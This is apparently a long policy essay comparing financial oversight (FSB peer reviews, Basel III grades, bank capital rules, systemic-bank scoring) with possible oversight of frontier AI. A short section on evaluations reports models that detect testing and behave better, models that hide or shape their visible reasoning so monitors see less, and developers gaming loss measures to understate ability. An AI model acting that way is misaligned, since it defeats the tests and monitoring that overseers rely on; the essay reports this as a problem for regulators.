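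The FSB's recommendations didn't lead to all the finished frameworks either. Japan, Bermuda and Thailand had passed their main laws by 2018, five years before the recommendations existed. A finished framework can also be incomplete. Crypto firms that borrow from customers or lend to them can spread losses quickly when prices fall, but the reviewers found that only Bermuda and the Bahamas, neither of them an FSB member, regulated this business comprehensively. The EU had deliberately left it out of its main crypto law. The reviewers accepted that a ban can reduce the risks if a country manages to enforce it, yet the lowest category includes China and Saudi Arabia, which prohibit crypto-asset activities altogether.

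The United States did not answer the questionnaire. The FSB explained that Congress was passing a stablecoin law at the time and that a presidential working group was publishing its own plan for digital assets. The review team relied on public documents and summarised the American plan in a long box with a subheading on "Recent Accomplishments". Two American officials, one from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston and one from a federal banking regulator, were on the team. The lack of an American response is a discouraging precedent for AI, because peer review is an obligation of FSB membership and most of the leading AI companies are based in the United States.

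The review was also slow compared with the market, appearing 27 months after the recommendations. In the year to August 2025, the value of all crypto-assets almost doubled, to about $4 trillion, and stablecoins grew by nearly three-quarters. Even so, the report was useful because it gave each government a list of gaps and showed which countries had already closed them. It also made eight recommendations, and the FSB urged jurisdictions to prioritize full implementation so that firms could not move to wherever the rules were weakest.

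The reviewers checked whether rules existed but not whether they worked. An AI review would probably have to start the same way. Officials can find out fairly easily whether a country requires developers to report accidents, but they need years of reports to tell whether the requirement has made anyone safer.

### Grades and their effects

Since 2012 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision has compared members' bank rules with the Basel standards, provision by provision, and graded them on a four-step scale from "compliant" to "non-compliant". In December 2014 its *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union* rated the EU "materially non-compliant" overall, the second-lowest grade.

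The record behind that verdict was mixed. According to the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* report on the EU, eight of the 14 components were compliant and four were largely compliant. One of the two failures concerned how banks use their own models to measure the risk of their loans. The other, as the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow explained, was an exemption for certain derivatives from a capital charge that covers the risk of the other party to a contract becoming less creditworthy. The United States also failed on two components but was rated "largely compliant" overall, as Central Banking's *Basel Committee* reported.

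The committee had warned European officials in 2012, when it published a preliminary assessment of the EU's draft rules. Fox Business' *Basel slams EU implementation of bank capital rules* described the assessment as unusually blunt and said it had touched a raw nerve. When the final grade arrived, the European Commission's *Statement On Basel Regulatory Consistency Assessment Of Basel III implementation* (2014) welcomed the programme in general, but pointed out that the EU applied a single rulebook, based on standards for large international banks, to all 8,000 of its banks. This was a fair point about scope, but it did not explain why the largest banks should have the exemptions too. Bruegel's *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III* noted that the EU was the only jurisdiction assessed by then to have failed, and argued that better compliance was in Europe's own long-term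 interest.

The grade changed little in EU law. Legislators kept the derivatives exemption, including in the revised rules that began to apply in January 2025. In 2019 they widened a discount that the assessors had also criticised, which lets banks hold less capital against loans to small companies. No host country shut out European banks as a result. The EU was large enough to tolerate a bad grade, and its legislators thought cheaper credit for European businesses mattered more.

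Grades seem to have more influence before they are published. The Basel Committee lets a jurisdiction amend its rules during the assessment and counts the amendments in the result. China's bank regulator amended its rules this way in 2013 and received an overall grade of "compliant". Officials who already want a change can warn their ministers that a poor grade is coming, which is harder to do with an FSB review that only describes progress.

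If a review doesn't grade countries, journalists may do so. On 9 October 2026 the FSB published a thematic review of the public money that authorities can call on when a large bank fails. The following month *Q&A* (Wood, 2026), an interview with the FSB's secretary general, John Schindler, carried a summary that put China and the EU among jurisdictions with a "failing grade" on these backstops. Journalists would probably do the same with any AI review that names countries, so a technology stability board might as well define its categories itself.

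### What Quarles found

By 2025 the G20 also had doubts about whether this monitoring worked. South Africa, which held the presidency, asked for a strategic review, and the FSB began examining how it encourages members to carry out reforms and how it checks on them. Randal Quarles led the small group of plenary members conducting the review, so the FSB was largely assessing itself.

The group's interim report in October 2025 covered some 15 years of reforms in five areas. Regulation Tomorrow's *G20 implementation monitoring review interim report* (2025) listed these as large banks, other financial firms, derivatives, the latest Basel rules and crypto-assets. The FSB acknowledged that members had not achieved "full, timely and consistent implementation", and that this left the financial system vulnerable to shocks. A&O Shearman's *FSB issues letter and G20 implementation monitoring review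 interim report* pointed out that the gaps remained despite an active monitoring programme.

The interim report therefore gives little support to the claim that peer review can make reluctant governments comply. But it doesn't show that the reviews achieved nothing, since nobody knows how much less members would have done without them. Quarles's group left examining the reasons for the gaps to its next phase. The FSB asked the group to assess the monitoring tools and recommend improvements in its final report, due in 2026. Anyone designing an AI board should take into account that the FSB's own members thought its procedure needed repair.

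### What AI reviewers would examine

A country's laws are the easiest thing to review. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents, and it lets the European Commission demand documents and impose fines. South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026. In the United States, the nearest equivalents are state laws. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. State laws need not prevent a review, since the crypto team was able to cover Canada's provincial securities regulators in a few lines.

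Elsewhere, reviewers would mainly examine a testing institute. They could ask whether it gets access to models before release, how many it has tested, and whom it tells when a model turns out to be dangerous. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested many frontier models, but it depends on agreements with the companies and cannot block a release. Britain would look strong if reviewers counted tests, but probably weaker if they asked what happens after a bad result. The tests are also unreliable in ways that make results hard to compare.

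Incident reporting seems to me the right place to start, because it is close to what Carney proposed in Shenzhen.

In a thematic review, a technology stability board could ask every member which incidents a developer must report, to whom and how quickly, and whether the authority shares any of that information with other countries. Members with no reporting requirement could say so. The FSB's handbook allows reviews in areas that have no international standard yet, so a board that followed it would not have to agree on one first.

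Reviewing AI companies directly would depart further from the FSB's model. FSB reviewers examine authorities, although they may send firms a questionnaire in a thematic review. When they need confidential information about a firm, the national authority collects it and shares it under a confidentiality agreement, sometimes only with the firm's consent. Most countries have no AI authority that could compel a developer to hand over such information, and rival states would hesitate to share it.

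### Existing practice

Two existing schemes each provide part of a peer review. One is the network of AI safety and security institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China was not a founding member. In December 2025 the network was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name omits the word "safety" and describes the members' joint work fairly well.

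They test models jointly. In the first exercise, in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could change the results. In the second, which Singapore led, members tested two openly available models in ten languages, including English, Telugu and Kiswahili. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes this second exercise, which used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts and showed that the strength of a model's safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The automated graders also varied in reliability, so people had to check their judgements.

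A third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cybersecurity. Nine members took part, but the United States did not. Because such tests were new, the participants focused more on problems of method than on the models' scores.

These exercises are valuable preparation for a peer review, since the institutes' staff have learned to question one another's methods and would make good reviewers. But the staff examined models together and did not assess whether any country, such as Japan, was overseeing its developers properly.

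The other scheme uses a questionnaire but has no peer review. In 2023 the G7 countries, under Japan's presidency, agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through the Hiroshima process. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, launched a reporting framework for the code in February 2025. Companies describe how they identify risks, protect their systems, handle incidents and label AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes their answers. In September 2025 the OECD analysed reports from 20 organisations and found that larger technology companies tended to have more advanced methods of managing risk, while few other organisations used tools such as watermarks to mark AI-generated content.

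Companies choose whether to take part in the Hiroshima framework, and the OECD does not audit their reports. An FSB review also starts from self-reported answers, but officials from other countries then ask for the underlying documents and argue about them in committee. A technology stability board could add that stage by having governments answer a matching questionnaire about how they use the companies' reports, and the institutes could supply the reviewers.

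### Reviewing a supervisor that does not exist

The main objection to peer review is that few countries have an AI supervisor to review. Canada's own AI bill lapsed when parliament was prorogued in January 2025, so reviewers visiting Ottawa that year would have found a new testing institute but no AI law to enforce. Reviews of a dozen such countries might each recommend creating an authority, which would hardly require a team of experts.

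A peer review may still push a country to create the missing authority, and the crypto review gives this some support. Several jurisdictions had recently given an authority new powers, as Türkiye did in 2024 when it put crypto firms under its Capital Markets Board. The reviewers also found governments recognising that their existing powers would not cover stablecoins and that they needed new rules. But the Capital Markets Board already had staff who knew how to license and inspect financial firms, and giving an existing supervisor another industry to watch is much easier than setting up a new supervisor.

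The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, provides a stronger example. In June 2000 it put the Philippines on a public list of uncooperative jurisdictions, and it later threatened countermeasures unless the country passed a suitable law by 30 September 2001. President Gloria Macapagal Arroyo signed one on 29 September, and the law created a council to enforce the new rules. Outside assessment can therefore lead a country to set up a new authority quickly, but here it came with a threat to the country's dealings with foreign banks. The FSB's letters and public statements are much weaker, and a technology stability board would start without any comparable threat.

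The reply therefore works best for governments already inclined to act. An AI minister who wants a budget for an institute, or a law to go with it, could cite a critical report from foreign colleagues when arguing with the finance ministry. A government that opposes AI regulation could ignore the report, or leave the questionnaire unanswered as the US government did in 2025.

A first review can also be useful where a country has no supervisor. One of the crypto team's more useful findings was that 11 jurisdictions had no framework for stablecoins. An AI board could publish a similar table within a year or so if it kept to one subject, such as incident reporting. It would do better to examine lasting arrangements, such as who must receive a warning and what they can do about it, than the safety of particular models, because developers would probably have replaced them by the time the plenary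 approved the report.

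## Can AI safety be turned into common standards?

Without an agreed standard, peer reviewers can describe how a country oversees AI, but they can't judge whether its rules are strict enough. The Basel Committee could fail the EU in 2014 because it could compare European law with a detailed text, much of which set numerical requirements. Developers, governments and researchers have proposed several numbers for AI. Some are useful, but none yet serves as a standard the way a bank's capital ratio does.

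### A capital requirement, worked through

The best-known financial standard is Basel III, a set of rules on bank capital that the Basel Committee agreed in stages from 2010. Capital is, roughly, the shareholders' money in a bank. When borrowers default, the shareholders lose first, and depositors are safe for as long as the capital lasts. Basel III sets a minimum amount of capital, which depends on how risky the bank's lending is.

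Take a bank that has lent $60bn in mortgages and $40bn to companies. The mortgages have a risk weight of 30 per cent, since the bank can usually sell the house if the borrower stops paying, and the company loans have a weight of 100 per cent. The bank multiplies each amount by its weight and adds the results to find its risk-weighted assets:

$60bn × 30% + $40bn × 100% = $18bn + $40bn = $58bn

It then needs core capital of at least 4.5 per cent of that figure, plus a buffer of 2.5 per cent, for a total of 7 per cent of $58bn, or $4.06bn. Banks that the Basel Committee identifies as systemically important, based on their size, their links to other banks and a few similar measures, also face a surcharge. A surcharge of one percentage point would raise this bank's requirement to $4.64bn.

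Suppose house prices fall and the bank loses $1.2bn on its mortgages. Its capital drops to $3.44bn, or about 6 per cent of its risk-weighted assets. The bank is still above the 4.5 per cent minimum, but it has used up part of its buffer, so it must restrict dividends and bonuses until it rebuilds the buffer. If the ratio fell below the minimum, the supervisor could take much harsher steps. The bank's managers know these rules before they make the loans.

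The calculation is simple because much work came before it. Banks and supervisors in different countries mean nearly the same thing by "capital" and "mortgage". Outside auditors check the accounts that the figures come from. The risk weights draw on decades of records of how many borrowers defaulted and how much lenders recovered. When the ratio is too low, a supervisor has the legal power to intervene.

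The weights are the weak point, because large banks may use their own models to estimate risk, with their supervisor's approval, and a bank that finds less risk needs less capital. If the bank in the example weighted its mortgages at 10 per cent and its company loans at 60 per cent, its risk-weighted assets would fall to $30bn and its requirement, with the surcharge, to $2.4bn, even though its loans were the same. In 2013 the Basel Committee asked 32 large banks to assess the same hypothetical borrowers, and their answers differed enough to move a capital ratio of 10 per cent by up to two percentage points either way.

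In response, the committee agreed in December 2017 that a bank's own models may not bring its risk-weighted assets below 72.5 per cent of what the standard weights would give. For this bank that floor is about $42bn, so it would need at least $3.36bn of capital. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026), a draft issued with two other American agencies, would go further and stop the largest banks from using internal models for credit and operational risk.

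AI has no close equivalent of bank capital. A dollar of capital absorbs a dollar of loss whether the cause was a housing crash or a dishonest trader, so a supervisor can make a bank safer by requiring more capital, without knowing what will go wrong. The available metrics for AI measure how powerful a model is or, less often, how careful its developer has been.

### Counting operations

The easiest number to obtain is the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Unlike in finance, the phrase here means large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society that could spread across the EU. A single model can pose this risk without any chain of failing companies.

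A common rule of thumb is that the number of operations needed to train a model is six times its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) times the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's threshold. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and a similar amount of text, took nearly four times the threshold.

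Developers can do this sum before they start training, an advantage over every other measure, which requires at least part of the model to exist. A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the European Commission, protect the model against theft and meet the Act's other duties for the most capable models. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show they are complying. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

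However, computation is only an input, and developers keep finding ways to get more from it. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had each used fewer than 10^26 operations in a training run, and in many cases far fewer. The Chinese technology site 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that these included models that had advanced the frontier. California counts later fine-tuning toward its threshold of 10^26 operations, but the threshold could still miss some of the models its legislators most wanted to cover.

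Bank regulators also use crude measures of size, but for a more limited purpose. The American proposal would apply its new calculation to banks with at least $700bn in assets, according to Orrick's *Federal banking regulators propose updates to modernize regulatory capital framework* (2026). That threshold determines which banks face the strictest rules, and the risk weights then determine how much capital those banks need. A compute threshold can work reasonably well for choosing who faces the strictest rules if somebody keeps it up to date, but a regulator can learn almost nothing from it about what precautions a particular model needs.

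### Thresholds for dangerous abilities

Several companies have published safety frameworks based on the principle that precautions should depend on what a model can do. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, explains the method. A developer first specifies dangerous abilities, such as helping people carry out an attack they could not manage alone, and then tests the model for them. In one kind of test, novices attempt a simulated attack with or without the model's help, and the testers compare the two groups' success rates. The results help the developer decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards.

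This resembles a risk weight more than a count of operations does, because more danger leads to more protection. But each company writes its own thresholds, usually runs the tests itself and decides what the results mean. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each have their own names for the levels, and a "high" rating at one company has no fixed equivalent at another. Signatories of the EU code also define their own risk tiers. Every developer is in effect using what banks call an internal model, a practice that American regulators want to end for the largest banks' loans.

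A technology stability board could help by working on common definitions. For example, it could get developers and testing institutes to agree on how much a model must improve novices' results before it counts as dangerous, and on how many novices a test needs. The Basel Committee has spent most of its existence on similarly dry questions.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It gives the developer more freedom but also a heavier burden. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil installations after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. Operators had to explain how they would prevent and survive a fire on their own platform, rather than complete a general equipment checklist. The approach suits AI because a developer can adapt the argument to a new model without waiting for regulators to update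 a rule.

The engineers who write an oil platform's safety case know how gas ignites and at what temperature steel weakens. AI researchers have no comparable theory of why a model behaves as it does, so a safety case for a frontier model has to rely heavily on evaluations.

### How evaluations mislead

One problem is that tests become less useful as models approach the maximum score. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic subjects, was a standard measure of progress for several years. The newsletter Understanding AI traced the rise in scores from 43.9 per cent for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4 per cent for GPT-4 and 90.2 per cent for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model that gives correct answers can't score much above 93 per cent. Companies have since stopped reporting the results.

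A test that models can pass completely is a bigger problem for judging safety than for ranking models. When a model fails at a dangerous task, that is some evidence that releasing it won't help anyone carry the task out. When it succeeds at everything in the test, the testers learn only that its ability is at least that high. The LessWrong essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that companies justify releases partly by showing an upper limit on the risk, and that tests able to show one are becoming scarce. One possible solution is to use problems that no human has solved. These measure mathematical ability well, but it is hard to see how they would show that a model is harmless.

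A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Banks do something similar when they tidy up their balance sheets before a reporting date, but a supervisor can ask for the figures from any other day. Testers have sometimes been able to read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers and check it for signs of deception or awareness of the test.

That check is becoming less reliable. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute also found that other methods cannot yet fully replace reading the reasoning. A standard that required every developer to pass the same evaluations would have the same faults, and might make them worse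 because developers would know exactly which tests their models had to pass.

Evaluations are still worth requiring, because a bad result is informative even when a good one isn't, and testers have found many problems that developers then fixed. But an inspector learns much less from a pass in an AI report than from an 8 per cent capital ratio in a bank's accounts.

### The argument over perplexity

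In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that does not require guessing which dangerous abilities to test for. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued for perplexity as a measure that developers could compare and use in shared safety standards.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Testers take a passage the model has not seen and record the probability it gave to each token that came next. If every correct token had a probability of one half, the perplexity would be 2, as though the model were always choosing between two equally likely options. Researchers usually use the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average of −ln p over all the tokens, where p is the probability of the correct token. A perplexity of 2 has a logarithm of about 0.69, and lower is better. They also call this logarithm pretraining loss, after the first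 stage of training, in which a model learns by predicting enormous amounts of text.

Pachocki reasoned that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, so the figure would reflect progress even in areas nobody was testing. He expected "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.7, but admitted that he didn't know what they would be. He proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would commit not to cross until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone was a successor to monitoring models' written reasoning.

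On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and laboratories would show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web reported the proposal in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

OpenAI's plan is the AI proposal most like a capital rule, since it has one main number, a series of limits and a consequence known in advance. An accounting problem emerged on the day the plan appeared. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token.

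Suppose two models predict a 400-character passage equally well, and the values of −ln p add up to 80 for each. If the first splits the passage into 100 tokens and the second into 120, their losses per token are 0.8 and 0.67, and only the second would be past the range that worried Pachocki. Dividing by characters instead gives 0.2 for both, and OpenAI staff quickly replied that such adjustments are not hard.

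They are probably right about the arithmetic, but choosing the text is harder. OpenAI measured its models on unpublished material from its own codebase, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, which evaluates AI models. Other companies can't repeat the measurement unless OpenAI gives them the text, and they could then train on it. A neutral body would have to keep a secret collection of text and run every company's models on it. A testing institute could do this, and a technology stability board could choose the institute.

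Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, published the company's loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

His main objection was that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that has a model practise tasks such as solving problems and writing code, and rewards the attempts that succeed. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gave his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's composite measure of general ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. The blog Don't Worry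 About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) had pointed out that OpenAI's own chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later.

Kaplan also thought the measure was easy to game. Just as a bank can game its ratio by understating risk, a developer could make its model look worse than it is. It could adjust the training, at almost no cost, so that the loss went up while the model's useful abilities stayed the same. Davidmanheim agreed that a company could do this deliberately, but thought perplexity was harder to manipulate than most alternatives.

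His remaining objection was that companies under a limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers the more likely source of unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of environments for such training, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) noted a related concern from Anthropic's reply, that laboratories could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. Progress would then build up during the pause and appear later.

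These objections are convincing against a limit on perplexity alone. But Pachocki had written "perplexity and other measurements", so the two companies may disagree less than the exchange suggests. Kaplan would also measure a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The first two require evaluations, whose faults led people to look for a simpler number.

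Both men in this argument work for companies that any limit would bind, and each knows far more about his own company's unreleased models than the public does. Banks also lobbied hard over risk weights, but supervisors wrote the final weights.

### Basel III's timetable

If governments did settle on a measure, they would still have to turn it into law. The Basel Committee's members agreed on the first part of Basel III in September 2010, and the G20's leaders endorsed it that November. Most large jurisdictions had it in force within about four years. The final part, which includes the floor on banks' own models, has taken much longer.

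| | First part (agreed 2010) | Final part (agreed December 2017, originally due January 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | In force from 2014 | First proposal in 2023, later withdrawn; new proposal in March 2026; final vote expected in December 2026 |
| European Union | In force from 2014 | In force from January 2025, except for trading risk, which the Commission postponed to January 2027 |
| United Kingdom | In force from 2014, as an EU member | Due from January 2027, with some rules on trading risk a year later |

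Most of the American delay was political. The 2023 proposal would have raised the largest banks' capital requirements by about 19 per cent in total and drew more than 350 comment letters, according to *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026) from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that welcomed the proposal's failure. Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026) attributed the failure to opposition from Congress, the banks and Federal Reserve governors.

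The 2026 version would lower requirements by about 4.8 per cent for the largest banks. Michael Barr, who had championed the earlier proposal, cast the Federal Reserve board's only vote against it. He warned that its departures from the international text on trading risk could start a race to the bottom. The draft also set no deadline for banks to comply (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*). On 1 December Michelle Bowman told Congress that she expected the final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed set to finalize 'Basel' bank capital rules by end of year*).

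So the United States is completing in 2026 a package that began in 2010. The Basel Committee agreed on the final part in December 2017, before OpenAI published its first GPT model. Since GPT-3.5 in 2022, OpenAI has measured the loss of 13 models, or roughly one every four months. Anthropic's chart ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The public had three months to comment on the American capital proposal, about as long as the gap between one frontier model and the next.

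Progress has also become faster. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on a general index of ability grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. Cotra and Denain found that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI's models would have needed most of a year to go from 0.7 to 0.68 at the earlier rate, but would need only about seven weeks at the later one. The figures come from a small amount of test text, and the steeper trend from less than a year of models, so the rate may not last. If it does, models could cross that whole range between two meetings of a committee that meets twice a year.

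A good AI standard wouldn't need rewriting for every model, just as a Basel capital ratio doesn't need rewriting every time a bank launches a product. The EU's compute threshold has been in law since 2024, and the Commission can change the figure without new legislation. Governments could write other limits the same way, with the measure in the law and the number in an annex that officials update. This would give officials a lot of discretion, and companies would lobby them over how they used it.

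### Agreeing on a process first

Supporters of a softer approach reply that governments can agree on principles and procedures much faster than on ratios. The record mostly supports them. The G7 agreed its Hiroshima code of conduct in about five months in 2023, and the EU's code of practice took less than a year to write. On 29 September 2026, two weeks after Carney's interview, President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the audits are to be independent and that Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

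These texts were quick to produce largely because none of them contains a ratio. Process standards can also be slow once they are detailed enough to enforce. In 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for technical standards to support the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, and the bodies missed their April 2025 deadline.

The more serious weakness is that a company can follow a good process and still release a dangerous model. An auditor can usefully check whether a developer tested the version it released, whether outsiders had access, who saw the results and whether any of those people could stop the launch. But when the tests show that the model gives novices a modest amount of help with something terrible, the auditor has no agreed threshold, like the minimums set for banks, for judging whether that is too much.

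Even in banking, common standards began with process. The Basel Committee's first major agreement, in 1975, dealt with which country should supervise a bank's foreign branches and contained no capital ratio. The committee set a common minimum ratio of 8 per cent in 1988. In the 13 years between, supervisors learned how one another's banks kept their accounts and became alarmed that capital was falling as competition grew.

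A technology stability board could follow the same order, and setting common standards would be its most useful early work. It could begin with requirements that most of the companies already accept in some form: test before release, let an outside body repeat the tests, name the person who can stop a launch and report what goes wrong afterwards. If the reports used common definitions, they would gradually build a record of which warning signs came before actual harm, which is what AI most lacks compared with banking. Officials could then use that evidence to set limits, as they did with mortgages. The method depends on early failures being small enough to learn from, which was usually true of bad loans and may not be true of frontier AI.

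## What would a technology stability board monitor?

Carney's first suggestion in Shenzhen was that countries develop ways to monitor AI. The FSB published its first report on AI in finance in 2017, but the FSB focuses on banks and markets. A technology stability board would have to monitor AI companies and the people who rely on them.

### How the FSB looks for weaknesses

The Standing Committee on Assessment of Vulnerabilities, chaired by Bank of Canada governor Tiff Macklem, does most of this work. According to the FSB's *Vulnerabilities Assessment*, the committee relies heavily on analysis from its members, including the IMF and the BIS, and a technical subgroup discusses new risks. The committee focuses on problems that could spread from one country's financial system to another's, which a national authority would struggle to see alone. It reports to the plenary and alerts the relevant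 standard-setting body if a problem seems to need a new rule.

Since 2021 the committee has used a surveillance framework with common terms for its members. A shock is an event, such as a sudden fall in house prices. A vulnerability is a condition that makes the shock more damaging, such as heavy borrowing by the banks that lent against those houses. The FSB also considers resilience, so a large vulnerability with strong defences may matter less than a smaller one with none. Members separate vulnerabilities that matter now from those that may matter in two to three years or later, according to XBRL International's *Financial Stability Board launches surveillance framework* (2021).

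This approach suits AI because nobody has to predict the shock. A board could establish that hundreds of hospitals depend on one model without knowing whether a hacker, a power failure or a government will take it offline.

The FSB and the IMF run early-warning exercises for less likely but more disruptive events. Their staff work through scenarios and present them in confidence to finance ministers and central bank governors. Staff running an AI version might ask what each country would do if its most widely used model disappeared for a month, or if criminals got hold of a model that could break into most banks.

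Such an exercise can only cover what somebody has thought of. In June 2026 Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a conference of central bankers that "we were surprised this Spring" by models that find weaknesses in software. She said the length of the software tasks that the latest models could complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and about every four months in 2024, and might now be doubling even faster. A scenario that officials write for one annual meeting may be out of date by the next.

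The FSB also needs data, which it mostly gets from national authorities. In 2009 it and the IMF began a programme to fill the data gaps revealed by the financial crisis, and since 2013 the BIS has run a data hub on the largest banks' exposures to one another. Coverage outside banking is still patchy, even though the financial industry produces audited accounts. In April 2026, 17 years after its founding, the FSB was working on leveraged bets on government bonds, work that Claims Journal's *Global Financial Watchdog to Share Insights on Anthropic's Mythos* called its first targeted attempt to get better data on non-banks.

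### Ranking the banks

The FSB's best-known monitoring product is its yearly list of systemically important banks. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* sets out the scoring method, which gives equal weight to five criteria: size, interconnectedness, substitutability, complexity and cross-border activity. The method measures them with 13 indicators, such as the payments a bank processes and the money it owes to other financial firms.

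For each indicator, supervisors divide the bank's figure by the total for a sample of large banks. They average these shares within each criterion, then across the five, and multiply by 10,000:

score = average share across the five criteria × 10,000

Suppose a bank has 3 per cent of the sample's size, 2 per cent of its interconnectedness, 4 per cent of its substitutability measure, and 3 per cent each of its complexity and cross-border activity. The average is 3 per cent, so the bank scores 300. A score of 130 puts a bank on the list, and 300 puts it in the second of five groups, where it needs extra capital worth 1.5 per cent of its risk-weighted assets. Supervisors can use their judgement to depart from this calculation.

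The latest list, dated 25 November 2026, has the same 29 banks as the year before. According to 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), a Chinese business report, BNP Paribas moved up to the third group and Japan's MUFG moved down to the first. JPMorgan Chase was the only bank in the fourth. The fifth group is empty. The Basel Committee designed it that way to discourage the biggest banks from growing into it.

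The Basel Committee designed the score to measure how much damage a bank's failure would do to the financial system and the wider economy, not how likely the bank is to fail. A very safe bank can therefore rank near the top.

The FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025) mostly used figures from the end of 2024, and the capital requirements it set apply from January 2027. An AI list could not follow the same timetable, because frontier AI changes far more in two years than large banks, which change little.

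### Scoring an imaginary AI developer

This table describes an imaginary developer in a sample of ten. The figures are invented, and so are the AI measures, because no authority has adopted any.

| Criterion | Typical measure for a bank | Possible measure for an AI developer | Invented share of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Total loans and other exposures | Amount of text and code its models process | 25% |
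| Interconnectedness | Debts to and from other financial firms | Other companies' products that run on its models | 35% |
| Substitutability | Payments and custody services | Critical uses with no tested alternative | 30% |
| Complexity | Derivatives and assets that are hard to value | AI agents with permission to act in other systems | 20% |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and liabilities abroad | Use outside the home country | 40% |

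The average share is 30 per cent, which gives a score of 3,000. The bank threshold of 130 would be useless here, because the average score among ten companies is always 1,000. A board could choose a higher threshold, but it would still be measuring each company against the others. If every developer's business doubled, no score would change, although the world would depend on AI much more.

Substitutability carries over best. An outage does more harm to customers who cannot quickly switch to another model, which may be the case for those who have spent a year building around a single one. Cross-border activity and size also carry over well, as long as the board measures size by use and not by the company's market value.

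Interconnectedness applies only partly to AI. Banks lend to one another, so when one fails, others lose money directly. AI developers mostly share suppliers, such as cloud companies and chipmakers, and customers in turn depend on the developers. AI companies also have some financial links. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) noted that Andrew Bailey's August letter to the G20 drew attention to growing cross-investment between AI companies and the big cloud providers, which could spread shocks across markets and borders.

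Complexity is the hardest criterion to apply to AI developers. A bank with many derivatives is slow and expensive to wind down, and supervisors can count the contracts. Counting the agents that a developer's customers have deployed in other systems would give some idea of how hard a shutdown would be. But much of what makes a frontier model difficult to understand is inside the model, and nobody has a good unit for measuring it.

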